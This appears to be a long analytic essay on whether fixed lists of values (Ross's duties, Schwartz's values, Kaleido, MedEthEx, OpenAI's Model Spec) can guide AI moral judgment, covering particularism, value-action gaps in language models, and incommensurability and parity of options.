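Ross limits how much the weights can vary, though. He thinks a promise gives way to helping others only when the good at stake is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial. He also thinks that people generally shouldn't kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give to another. These limits are vague, but they rule out a lot. On Ross's view, someone who broke a promise to make a stranger's afternoon slightly more pleasant would be acting wrongly, even if they judged it to be right.

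The list gives much less guidance when the promise is fairly important and the good at stake is fairly large. Ross leaves these cases to judgment and accepts that doing the right thing is partly a matter of luck. A model that receives only the names of his duties lacks even the priorities he does give, such as that not harming people usually matters more than helping them.

### Reasons that change sides

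Moral particularists think Ross conceded too little to context. *Moral Particularism* (Väyrynen, 2011) describes particularism as a family of views that oppose giving moral principles any fundamental role, while generalists think principles do have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross seems to be a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about what a person should do overall.

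Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects even general principles about prima facie duties. His main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither. One of Dancy's own examples is a boy who squashes worms for fun. Pleasure is usually a reason for doing something, but Dancy thinks the boy's pleasure makes this act worse.

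Particularists have names for the parts of a situation that produce these changes, and each corresponds to a change in the score:

- A defeater removes a reason. If a remark is offensive, the fact that it is funny may not count for it at all, so s falls to 0.
- An enabler lets something be a reason. A joke needs a receptive audience, and without one s stays at 0.
- An intensifier makes a reason stronger. Humor matters more when the mood is unduly somber, so w rises. An attenuator lowers it.

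A holist has to distinguish a defeated reason from an outweighed one. Someone who lies because another reason outweighs honesty still has something to regret, but a poker player who bluffs does not, because the context of the game defeats the reason to be honest.

Berker explains in *Particular Reasons* that, for particularists, the search for a set of basic principles is hopeless, whether the set has seven members or 207. But how much the argument threatens a fixed list seems to depend on what is on the list. Being funny is a descriptive feature of a remark, while justice and benevolence are already moral ideas. It is easy to think of a remark that someone shouldn't make because it is funny, but much harder to think of an act that someone shouldn't do because it is just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some particularists accept that the justice of an act always counts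 in its favor, but Dancy doesn't.

Holism also matters less for a descriptive list than for a normative one. Schwartz's list includes hedonism, but he doesn't claim that pleasure always justifies an act. The boy may well be motivated by pleasure even if his pleasure makes the act worse. A researcher can therefore correctly label his behavior "hedonism", but a developer would be wrong to count that label in the behavior's favor.

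In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, Garrett Cullity discusses a weaker view, "weak particularism". It holds that whether some descriptive considerations count for or against an act depends on context, while others always count the same way. Suffering caused to an animal, for example, plausibly always counts against an act. If weak particularism is true, someone could build a normative list from the considerations that always count the same way. Cullity points out that defenders of the view can't argue for it from the claim that all reasons are holistic, because they believe some aren't. They have to make the case for each consideration separately.

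### How defenders of principles reply

One reply is that holists have described the reasons incompletely. Brad Hooker and others suggest that what Dancy calls reasons, enablers and defeaters are parts of one larger reason. The full reason to make the joke is that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome to this audience, and that larger reason might always count in favor. But reasons this detailed rarely occur twice, so a list of them would look more like the 12,800 differently worded duties that GPT-4 produced for ValuePrism than like Ross's seven.

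Hooker has also argued that people would find it hard to trust someone who accepted no principles, since they couldn't count on that person to keep treating a promise as a reason to act. A particularist can reply that a sensitive person will usually recognize when a promise matters. But the worry is serious for a chatbot with millions of users, who have little chance to learn its judgment as they would a friend's.

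Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make what is probably the most important reply. They accept that holism could be true but deny that it supports particularism, because context might change reasons according to rules. Their example is Kant, who on their reading thought that a person's happiness counts in favor of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Whether happiness counts then varies with context, as holists expect, but a principle describes when it counts. Väyrynen has made the same point. Dancy answers that principles of this kind would be "cosmic accidents" if holism were true. McKeever and Ridge respond that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness and rightness are, not on whether reasons vary with context.

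McKeever and Ridge also argue that moral knowledge requires such patterns. People can often judge a new kind of case correctly, and they say this would be hard to explain unless a limited number of considerations mattered and a limited number of enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people learn many things without relying on principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar situations.

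Väyrynen thinks "hedged" principles are enough. Roughly, a hedged principle holds that a feature such as lying counts against an act as long as whatever normally makes it matter is present. Lying normally matters because it misleads people who are relying on the speaker. Nobody relies on a poker player's bluff, so the principle doesn't apply. The hedge explains why honesty is irrelevant to the bluff without listing every exception in advance.

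Selim Berker argues against particularism. He says particularists are committed to the view that no finite rule describes how the reasons in a given case combine to make an act right or wrong. If so, he thinks, it is unclear what it means for a consideration to "count in favor" of anything. A weighted score with unlimited weights has a similar problem, because saying that honesty counts against a lie conveys very little if that has no regular connection to the verdict.

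These replies are fairly convincing as a defense of lists in general. Holism is compatible with a short list as long as regular conditions determine when each entry counts. But such conditions could exist without anyone having written them down for Schwartz's values or Ross's duties. A language model may have learned many of them from text. Its parameters would then contain a finite rule, but one with billions of numbers, which a person couldn't learn or check as they could a principle.

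### Names that need interpretation

Even a complete set of weights would not settle what the listed values mean. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called ideas such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" concepts. They describe the world, so someone who calls an act cowardly can be wrong about the facts. They also usually give people a reason to act or not to act. Thin concepts such as "good" and "right" describe much less.

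Williams thought that an outsider could learn to use a community's thick concepts without sharing its values, but only by understanding what the community cares about. A list of neutral features wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show how to extend the concept to new cases. For example, someone could learn that a loyal employee doesn't leak documents or join a rival firm, and still not know whether reporting the firm's fraud to the police is disloyal. To answer that, they would need to know what people value in loyalty.

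A short definition can reduce this difficulty but doesn't remove it. Schwartz's definition of benevolence excludes strangers but leaves open what the welfare of friends and family consists of. Two models could both score 5 for benevolence even if one tends to help a friend do what he wants and the other tends to talk him out of it.

Henry Richardson proposed a way to use this openness in a 1990 article on specifying norms. He thought people should resolve a moral conflict by making one of the norms more specific, adding details about who should do what, when and how. He rejected two other accounts, deducing an answer from a rule and weighing rules against each other by intuition. The new norm has to be a narrower version of the old one, and the added details have to be relevant to it. For example, "don't deceive people" might become "don't deceive people about things they will base a decision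 on". The lie about the dress then no longer violates the norm, assuming it is too late to change the dress, but the lie about the contract still does, and no one has had to decide how much weight to give honesty.

Someone could easily abuse specification by inventing an exception whenever a norm becomes inconvenient. Richardson answers that a specification has to fit with the person's other norms and also applies to later cases. Someone who accepts the new norm about deception can't object when a friend tells them a comforting lie about their own wedding clothes. Specification therefore restricts what the list allows in a way that choosing new weights for each case does not.

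A pluralist may object that specification makes conflicts disappear too easily. If the lie about the dress no longer violates any norm, the liar has nothing to regret, and regret was one of the main reasons for believing in several values. It seems more plausible that people treat some lies as no violation of honesty and others as justified violations.

### Schwartz's goals across situations

Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, so someone who values obedience is supposed to value it at work, at school and with friends. However, a value's influence on action can vary with context. Schwartz has written that values influence action when they are relevant in the situation, and so likely to be activated, and when they are important to the person. Someone who values independence will react strongly if a manager starts checking all their email, but may hardly think about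 independence during a quiet weekend.

This partly answers the problem of context. In the score, each person has a stable set of weights, and the situation determines which values are relevant. Valence can also vary, because the same act may serve a goal in one place and frustrate it in another. Speaking up in a meeting might help someone's career at one company and hurt it at another, even though they value achievement just as much at both.

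Schwartz's theory doesn't allow the weight a person gives each value to change with the situation. It can explain why an ambitious lawyer is generous with her family on a Saturday when no work is waiting, since achievement isn't relevant then and her priorities needn't have changed. But if a client called that Saturday with a lucrative case, she might turn it down to stay with her children, although she would have missed their school play for the same case on a Tuesday. Achievement and benevolence are relevant on both days, and she seems to weigh them differently.

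Schwartz's questionnaires measure how important a value is to someone in general, so they can't show whether its importance changes with context. A respondent who weighs achievement heavily at work and lightly at home will probably report something in between. Schwartz's theory also can't settle Ross's question of when another duty should override a promise, because it describes what people value, not what they ought to do.

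### Three versions of a kiss

Kaleido, the model trained on GPT-4's lists of values, gives separate scores for relevance and valence, so it can represent at least two kinds of context dependence. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of one situation:

| Situation | Consent | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Leticia kisses Marco | Relevant; could support or oppose | Not usually relevant |
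| Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree | Relevant; opposes | Not usually relevant |
| Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick | Relevant; could support or oppose | Relevant; opposes |

Affection is relevant in all three. The change in health is a clear example of relevance that depends on context. The change in consent is a less clear example, because the first description omits whether Marco agrees and the second includes it. Consent presumably counts against kissing people against their will in every case, so the label changes because a fact is filled in. A generalist would expect this as much as a particularist would.

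Sorensen and colleagues call the example qualitative. They say it isn't cherry-picked and that the same thing happened with other variations they tried, but they give no count. The example shows that Kaleido can respond sensibly to a changed detail, but not how often it does. Kaleido's relevance scores warrant particular caution because they correlate only weakly with people's judgments.

A stronger test would use many pairs of situations that differ in one detail and have people judge the relevance, valence and weight of each value in both. It should include details that make no difference, such as swapping the names Leticia and Marco, because a model that changes its scores after every edit isn't usefully sensitive to context. The study of 106 models by Zhang and colleagues systematically varied conditions such as risk and social norms, but the human respondents hadn't answered under those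 conditions, so it can't show whether the models changed their answers when people would have.

Kaleido's "either" label covers values that could support or oppose an act depending on context or interpretation. For gambling with one's boss, Kaleido gives this label to autonomy. This is more accurate than forcing a choice, but it doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. A detail may be missing, as with the kiss. The act may promote autonomy in one way and restrict it in another. Or people may understand autonomy differently. More information about the situation would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

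Sorensen and colleagues also turn Kaleido's output into a verdict, with a formula close to the general one:

V(a) = Σᵥ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

R is the relevance of a value given the act, and V(v | a) is its valence. A user can set the weight of any value to zero. Otherwise relevance serves as the weight, which is a problem in cases like Ross's, where someone breaks a minor appointment to help accident victims. The promise and the victims' welfare are both plainly relevant, so each could get a relevance score near 1, although the victims' welfare matters far more.

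The verdict also depends on how many values Kaleido lists on each side. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, it lists rule-following, law-abiding behavior and a duty to follow traffic laws, all of which oppose the action. These are nearly the same consideration, but the formula counts them three times. A fixed list with one entry for conformity would count them once.

On four sets of moral judgments, the formula's verdicts were more accurate than always giving the most common answer, by about 25 percentage points on two sets and by less than 2 on the others. Delphi, a model trained on judgments of this kind, was 8 to 30 points more accurate than the formula on all four. On one set, a simple correction to how scores were converted into labels raised the formula's accuracy from 48% to 63%, so the conversion accounted for part of the gap there. The missing weights could explain some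 of the rest, but Sorensen and colleagues didn't test this.

Kaleido's verdicts were also less certain for moral scenarios that other researchers had classed as highly ambiguous. Kaleido wasn't trained to predict ambiguity, so this suggests that the balance of listed values helps identify hard cases, even if the formula often fails to resolve them.

### Stated values and chosen actions

If the importance of a value varies with context, a model's general statements about its values should be an imperfect guide to what it chooses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured how far the two differ, in four steps:

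1. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario they used the 56 specific values from Schwartz's survey.
2. A language model wrote two actions for every value in every scenario, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. This produced 14,784 actions. In a sample of 90, annotators from the relevant cultures judged 88% to be correct.
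3. Seven models stated how far they agreed with each value in each scenario. Separately, they chose between the two actions. Each task used eight versions of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the results.
4. The researchers reduced both answers to "agree" or "disagree" and compared them, which gave 7,392 comparisons per model.

The answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of comparisons. The table shows four of the models, all of which have since been superseded.

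| | Conflicting answers | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in line with it | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 626 | 427 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 415 | 729 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 | 0.18 |

Shen and colleagues emphasize the F1 scores, which make the gap look much larger than the percentages do. They calculated F1 for the "disagree" answers, which are only 20% to 30% of the total, so a moderate number of conflicts lowers the score a lot. They estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. F1 also ranks the models differently, since GPT-4o had fewer conflicts than GPT-4o mini but a lower F1.

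GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is probably weak evidence about dependence on context. The model almost always chose the action that expressed the value, even when it had just rejected that value. The published figures imply that its choices would have conflicted with its statements about 22% of the time if the two were unrelated, which is close to the actual 19%. For GPT-4o mini the equivalent figure is about 29%, roughly twice the actual rate, so its statements helped predict its choices.

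The two answers can conflict without being inconsistent. Agreeing with a value indicates that it has some weight, while a choice depends on all the relevant values. Someone who misses an appointment to help accident victims can still care about keeping promises. Even a perfectly coherent model would sometimes choose against a value it endorses, and the study doesn't estimate how often to expect this.

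Some of the conflicts may also come from the meaning of the values. In a scenario about work in India, one model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Shen and colleagues treat this as a potential threat to people's autonomy, but most managers do the same things, which could equally express responsibility or achievement. In a scenario about religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. Williams thought a definition couldn't settle questions such as whether this is disloyal.

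The gap varied between countries for some models. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.46 for both the United States and Uganda. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the country, because the actions were written separately for each scenario. The Philippine version of "choosing own goals" may have involved a harder choice than the American one. Using the same pair of actions for both countries would be a better test.

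The study is good evidence that a profile of stated values doesn't fully predict a model's choices, even when the statements and choices concern the same country and topic. It can't show how much of the gap comes from context and how much from inconsistency. The choices were also answers to multiple-choice questions, so they may not match what a model would do as an agent with real tasks.

### Five values in OpenAI's Model Spec

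Developers face the same problem when they write down how a model should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, its public document on model behavior, around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

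The five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec are a fixed list, but applying them takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms, so what it requires will differ between a hospital and a kitchen. A new subsection of the spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

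The Spec doesn't leave everything to judgment, though. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Unlike a large weight, a firm limit holds however strongly the other values count against it. A chain of command also determines whose instructions apply when instructions conflict. These features restrict the possible verdicts without assigning a number to any of the five values.

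Some passages also specify the values in roughly Richardson's sense. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes one about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will want as a decision the user has already made. This gives a much better idea of what "human agency" requires than the name does, and it applies to many cases besides email.

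Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he criticizes many of the new examples because several considerations already point to the same answer. If he is right, this is a significant weakness, because a model can't learn how to weigh honesty, care and harm minimization against each other from an example in which all three favor the same reply. It could learn every such example perfectly and still handle the hard cases in ways that OpenAI didn't intend. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Pairs of examples in which changing one detail reverses the right answer would be more useful for teaching a model how the values apply and for testing whether it has learned this.

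## Whether a fixed list can represent incommensurable values

Developers who use training examples like those in the Model Spec assume that each case has a right answer for the model to learn. But if honesty supports one reply and care supports another, the two replies may not be equally good even though neither is better. A fixed list can name both values. The scores, rankings and rules that researchers build on the list are less able to represent the conflict, because most are designed to produce a winner or a tie.

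### No common unit, no comparison, and parity

Ruth Chang separates three ideas in *Hard Choices*:

- Two options are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. No unit shows how much more a lifetime achievement adds to someone's life than a slice of apple pie.
- Two options are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them at all. Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and nothing else positive can be said about how they compare.
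- Two options are on a par if they can be compared, although neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Choosing between incommensurable options can be easy, since a lifetime achievement is plainly worth more than a pie. The choice is difficult when the options are incomparable or on a par. In both cases the options are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

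Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this to mean that no correct weights for them exist, even for someone who knows all the facts. Pluralism makes it plausible that values lack a common unit, but options may still be ranked without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a monist, who holds that there is only one basic value, such as pleasure, might accept that some options are unranked, because two pleasures can differ in quality as well as amount.

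Joseph Raz argues that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Most people, for example, would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's argument is still a reason to be cautious about systems that score friendship and money on the same scale, since some users will think that doing so misunderstands friendship.

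### The small-improvement argument

Raz's best-known example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang calls the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
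4. If the original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. By step 3 that doesn't happen, so they aren't equally good.
5. The original careers are therefore unranked.

One objection is that people are simply unsure which career is better. Chang answers with an example about dessert. Someone may find neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier than the other, and like the pie more with whipped cream, yet still not find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. People can be wrong about careers, but they are normally the authority on what tastes better to them at that moment. Chang also cites experimental evidence that people judge this way.

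Vagueness is a more serious rival explanation. John Broome and others think that one of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) may hold between the careers, but that it is indeterminate which one. Broome's main argument relies on a principle to which philosophers have found many counterexamples. But the explanation is simpler, because everyone already accepts that some words have borderline cases.

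If the careers are unranked, they could be either incomparable or on a par. Chang argues for parity with a chain of comparisons. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. She thinks such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and comparability*, objects that this assumption may beg the question, because someone who believes in incomparability will expect it to begin somewhere in the series.

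Someone building a model most needs to know whether ignorance explains the failure to rank the two careers. If one career really is better and the best estimates of their value happen to be equal, a higher salary in law should settle the choice in favor of law, but it shouldn't if the careers are unranked.

### Why one number per option isn't enough

Suppose that a system gives each option a number u, and that one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Call the legal career L, the improved legal career L⁺ and the musical career M. Since neither L nor M is better, u(L) = u(M). Since L⁺ is better than L, u(L⁺) > u(L). Then u(L⁺) > u(M), so L⁺ is better than M, which contradicts step 3.

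A system that gives each option one number can't represent all three judgments, however it calculates that number. It could start from Schwartz's ten values or from thousands of values with open names, and it could change their weights from case to case.

A developer could require a minimum gap, say one point, before calling an option better. This works for one improvement but not for two in a row. If each of two raises improves the legal career by more than one point, the best version is more than two points above the original. The musical career would have to be within one point of both the original and the best version, which is impossible.

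Giving each option a range instead of a number helps more, but not enough. Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) that ranges are incompatible with parity. Suppose that one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's, and that both careers can be improved slightly. Each improved career's range then lies entirely above the range of the original. Since the improved legal career isn't better than the original musical career, the bottom of its range can't be above the top of the original musical career's range. The original legal range must therefore lie entirely below the improved musical range, so a slight improvement to the musical career would settle the choice after all.

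### A trivial benefit in Kaleido's formula

Kaleido's decision formula multiplies relevance by valence and adds up the results, so each act gets one number. The table uses invented scores to apply this formula to the lie to a friend.

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.72 |
| **Total** | | | **0** |
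| The lie saves a minute of conversation | 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| **New total** | | | **+0.02** |

Under the formula, a minute of conversation determines whether to deceive a friend. Lying and telling the truth tie until the saved minute is included, which makes lying score higher. If telling the truth saved the minute instead, the total would be −0.02 and telling the truth would score higher.

A total of zero can't distinguish values that balance exactly from values that are unranked. If honesty and the friend's well-being balanced exactly, like two equal sums of money, it would be reasonable to let a saved minute decide in favor of lying. If they are unranked, the person can agree that a lie that saves a minute is better than one that doesn't, and still deny that it is better than telling the truth.

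Sorensen and colleagues also use the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly it is spread over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 if one verdict is certain. They tested whether high entropy identifies hard cases in two datasets. One contained 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. The other contained actions for which crowdworkers had estimated how many people would agree with a judgment, and the researchers compared actions with estimates of at least 99% to actions with estimates below 50%. Entropy helped to predict which group a case belonged to in both datasets.

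This is useful evidence that Kaleido's output contains more than a verdict. Entropy also works better than the total in the invented example. If we convert the amounts for and against the lie into shares, the saved minute shifts them from 50/50 to about 50.7/49.3, and entropy falls only from 1 to 0.9999 bits. A system that left every high-entropy case undecided would leave this one undecided before and after the small improvement, as the argument requires.

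But entropy would be just as high for a choice between a $5.00 discount and a $5.10 discount, where the extra ten cents should decide the choice. It detects a close balance, whatever the reason. Missing information can also produce high entropy, through Kaleido's "either" label. Disagreement between people, which the second dataset measures, also differs from a conflict between values that one person can't rank.

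Entropy can also miss unranked options, because Kaleido counts near-duplicate values separately. If Kaleido listed honesty, integrity and trust with the same scores, the shares would become 75% against the lie and 25% for it. Entropy would fall to 0.81 bits, although the conflict would be the same.

### Learned rules in place of weights

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an early system that doesn't add up duties. They had first programmed a form of utilitarianism that multiplies pleasure by its likelihood and adds the results for everyone affected. They rejected it because it could justify killing one person to save five, and turned to Ross. They thought his theory needed a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, since otherwise people could rationalize doing whatever they wanted by claiming that the duty supporting it was the most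 important.

Their system, MedEthEx, advises on a single question. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. MedEthEx learns as follows:

1. An ethicist gives each action a level for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction), and identifies the right action.
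2. The program subtracts the levels of the wrong action from those of the right one.
3. It learns a rule for when one action "supersedes" another. The rule is a set of clauses, each with a minimum difference for every duty, and meeting any one clause is enough.

The researchers trained it on four of the 18 possible cases:

| Patient's reason for refusing | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
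|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held religious belief; refuses a lifesaving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumor; refuses medicine that would only ease symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denies having cancer; refuses chemotherapy that would add some months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Apparent depression; refuses surgery that could transform his life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Anderson and colleagues thought that fixed weights couldn't express how the duties relate, and no positive weights fit both their antibiotic case and their chemotherapy case. Let n, b and a be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b), and the chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

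The learned rule is to try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. The rule is easy to understand and covers all 18 cases, even though the system was trained on only four examples. It also fits Ross's view that avoiding harm takes priority over doing good.

However, the failure of weights doesn't show that the options are unranked, because a single number per action can still reproduce the rule. For example, an action could get 2 points for each level of non-maleficence and 1 for each level of beneficence, plus 13 points for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, 3 for accepting a less autonomous one and none for trying again. The right action then gets the higher total in every case. The weights failed because one extra step on the scale can't express how much more full autonomy matters, not because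 the duties can't be compared.

MedEthEx also never learned from hard choices, because the researchers used only cases on which ethicists agree. Its rule gives a verdict for every combination of levels. The researchers do accept that an advisory program could leave a dilemma to its user when ethicists don't agree on the answer.

A later system learns both the relevant duties and the rule. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, used it in four areas, including medication reminders and cars that can take control from the driver. They then gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority of them agreed with it on every question.

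The 88% figure is somewhat generous. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement was 95 out of 112, or about 85%. That is still high, but the questions came from areas where the researchers expected consensus, so the test can't show how GenEth handles options that ethicists consider unranked.

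GenEth's format cannot represent incommensurable options. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as sorting actions into ordered groups, with all the actions in a group equally preferable. If two actions are in the same group, an improved version of one must therefore rank above the other. According to the small-improvement argument, this does not hold for incommensurable options.

The driving principle that GenEth learned from six cases doesn't always produce a clear order, though. Suppose that taking control would keep the car in its lane but cause a collision, while leaving the driver alone would let the car leave its lane and avoid the collision. One clause makes taking control preferable because it does better at staying in the lane, and another makes leaving the driver alone preferable because it does better at preventing a collision. Avoiding the collision is plainly more important,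 so this result doesn't show that the options are on a par. It arises because the six cases didn't include this conflict.

J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticize the approach for relying on ethicists' intuitions. They cite evidence that irrelevant features of a situation affect people's moral intuitions, and they doubt that professionals do much better. They add that the approach doesn't help when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't decide such cases, but a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, because doing nothing also has consequences.

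Hooker and Kim's other objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that to oppose this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but if there were only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It is strange for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

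This objection is good against adding up scores but weaker against the learned rules. One of MedEthEx's clauses makes an action preferable whenever it is far enough ahead on autonomy, whatever the other duties favor. A similar clause could protect the manager no matter how many shareholders there were, but it would still rank the options, by letting one duty override the others.

### Forced choices and forced sorts

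Many studies of values in language models ask questions that don't allow "neither" as an answer. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) reports 366,120 forced choices by eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. About a third concern Schwartz's ten values, and the rest concern types of evidence and sources. Each prompt about values names two of them and a setting, such as a medical decision with a given severity and deadline. The model makes up a dilemma to fit and has to answer A or B.

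Lee then calculates each value's win rate, the share of its contests in which a model chose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism 92.2% of the time and power 5.3%. Universalism had the highest win rate for four of the models, and security had the highest for four others.

These win rates always produce a ranking, whatever the choices behind them. A model could choose one value over another half of the time because it treats them as equally important, because it can't rank them or because its choice depends on the details. If a model always chose security over benevolence, benevolence over tradition and tradition over security, the three values would have equal win rates in those contests, even though the choices are circular. Each answer also comes with a confidence score, which might help to identify hard choices, but the win rates don't take it into account.

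Lee ran each condition five times, with the model writing a new dilemma each time. All five choices agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of conditions, depending on the model, far above the 6% expected from coin flips. When Lee repeated identical prompts some weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time, so most of the variation comes from the changing dilemmas. Some dilemmas may really have favored different values. Others may have involved values that the model couldn't rank, so that a minor detail of the story decided the answer. The study can't separate these explanations.

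Sorting tasks require even more comparisons. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top column and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models had to rank all 140 statements from first to last, and the researchers then assigned the ranks to the same columns.

The 140 statements form 9,730 pairs, and a model's list orders every one of them. The columns leave 1,186 pairs unordered, so a person has to order the other 8,544, or 88%. Someone who thinks that ten statements are of the highest importance and can't be ranked against each other still has to move two of them to a lower column. Schwartz tried to avoid this kind of comparison by having people rate values separately.

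A forced format is a reasonable way to make trade-offs explicit, as the researchers want to do, and it can help predict what an agent will do when it has to act. But it can't show that people or models regard the losing value as less important. To find out, a researcher could allow the answers "better", "worse", "equally good" and "none of these", and then slightly improve each option in turn. A model that called the original options equally good should now prefer the improved one, while a model that considers them unranked should give the same answer as before.

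### Formats that leave options unranked

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that much of alignment research assumes from the start that people can rank any two options. Methods that learn from human preferences usually assume a reward or utility function, which gives each outcome a number. This assumes that people can always measure their values on a common scale. One of their counterexamples is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

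One proposal describes human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately for each value, then puts the values on a common scale as far as the context allows, and then decides, possibly with some pairs still unranked. A fixed list fits easily into the first stage, but whether the result respects incommensurability depends on the other two.

A partial order is the simplest format that can leave some pairs of options unranked. For instance, a system could count one option as better than another only if it is at least as good on every listed value and better on at least one. The system would then only need to compare options within each value, which is useful with scores like those of VALUEFLOW, which aren't on a common scale for different values. The disadvantage is that most real conflicts stay unranked, even when one option is much kinder and only slightly less honest.

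A set of admissible weights gives more guidance. The system calculates a total for every weighting that a reasonable person could accept, and it counts one option as better only if all of them agree. In this invented example, honesty can have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and kindness has the rest:

| Option | Honesty | Kindness | Total if honesty has 0.4 | Total if honesty has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
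| Blunt truth | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Lie | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Slightly kinder lie | 2 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Tactful truth | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The weightings differ on whether the blunt truth is better than the ordinary lie, so the system leaves the two unranked. All of them put the kinder lie above the ordinary lie, but they differ on whether it is better than the blunt truth. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The format can still produce a clear recommendation, because the tactful truth ranks above every other option on all the weightings. A simple partial order would not have ranked it first, since the blunt truth is more honest than the tactful truth and both lies are kinder.

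The two formats can also give different results for risky choices. Caspar Hare describes a choice between two gambles, which can be adapted to Raz's careers. In the first, someone gets a career in law if a coin lands heads and one in music if it lands tails, with a small raise either way. The second swaps the careers and has no raise. Whichever way the coin lands, the results of the two gambles are unranked, so comparing the results separately for heads and for tails gives no reason to choose the first gamble. But every weighting gives the first gamble a higher average. Hare thinks people should choose it, which supports using weightings.

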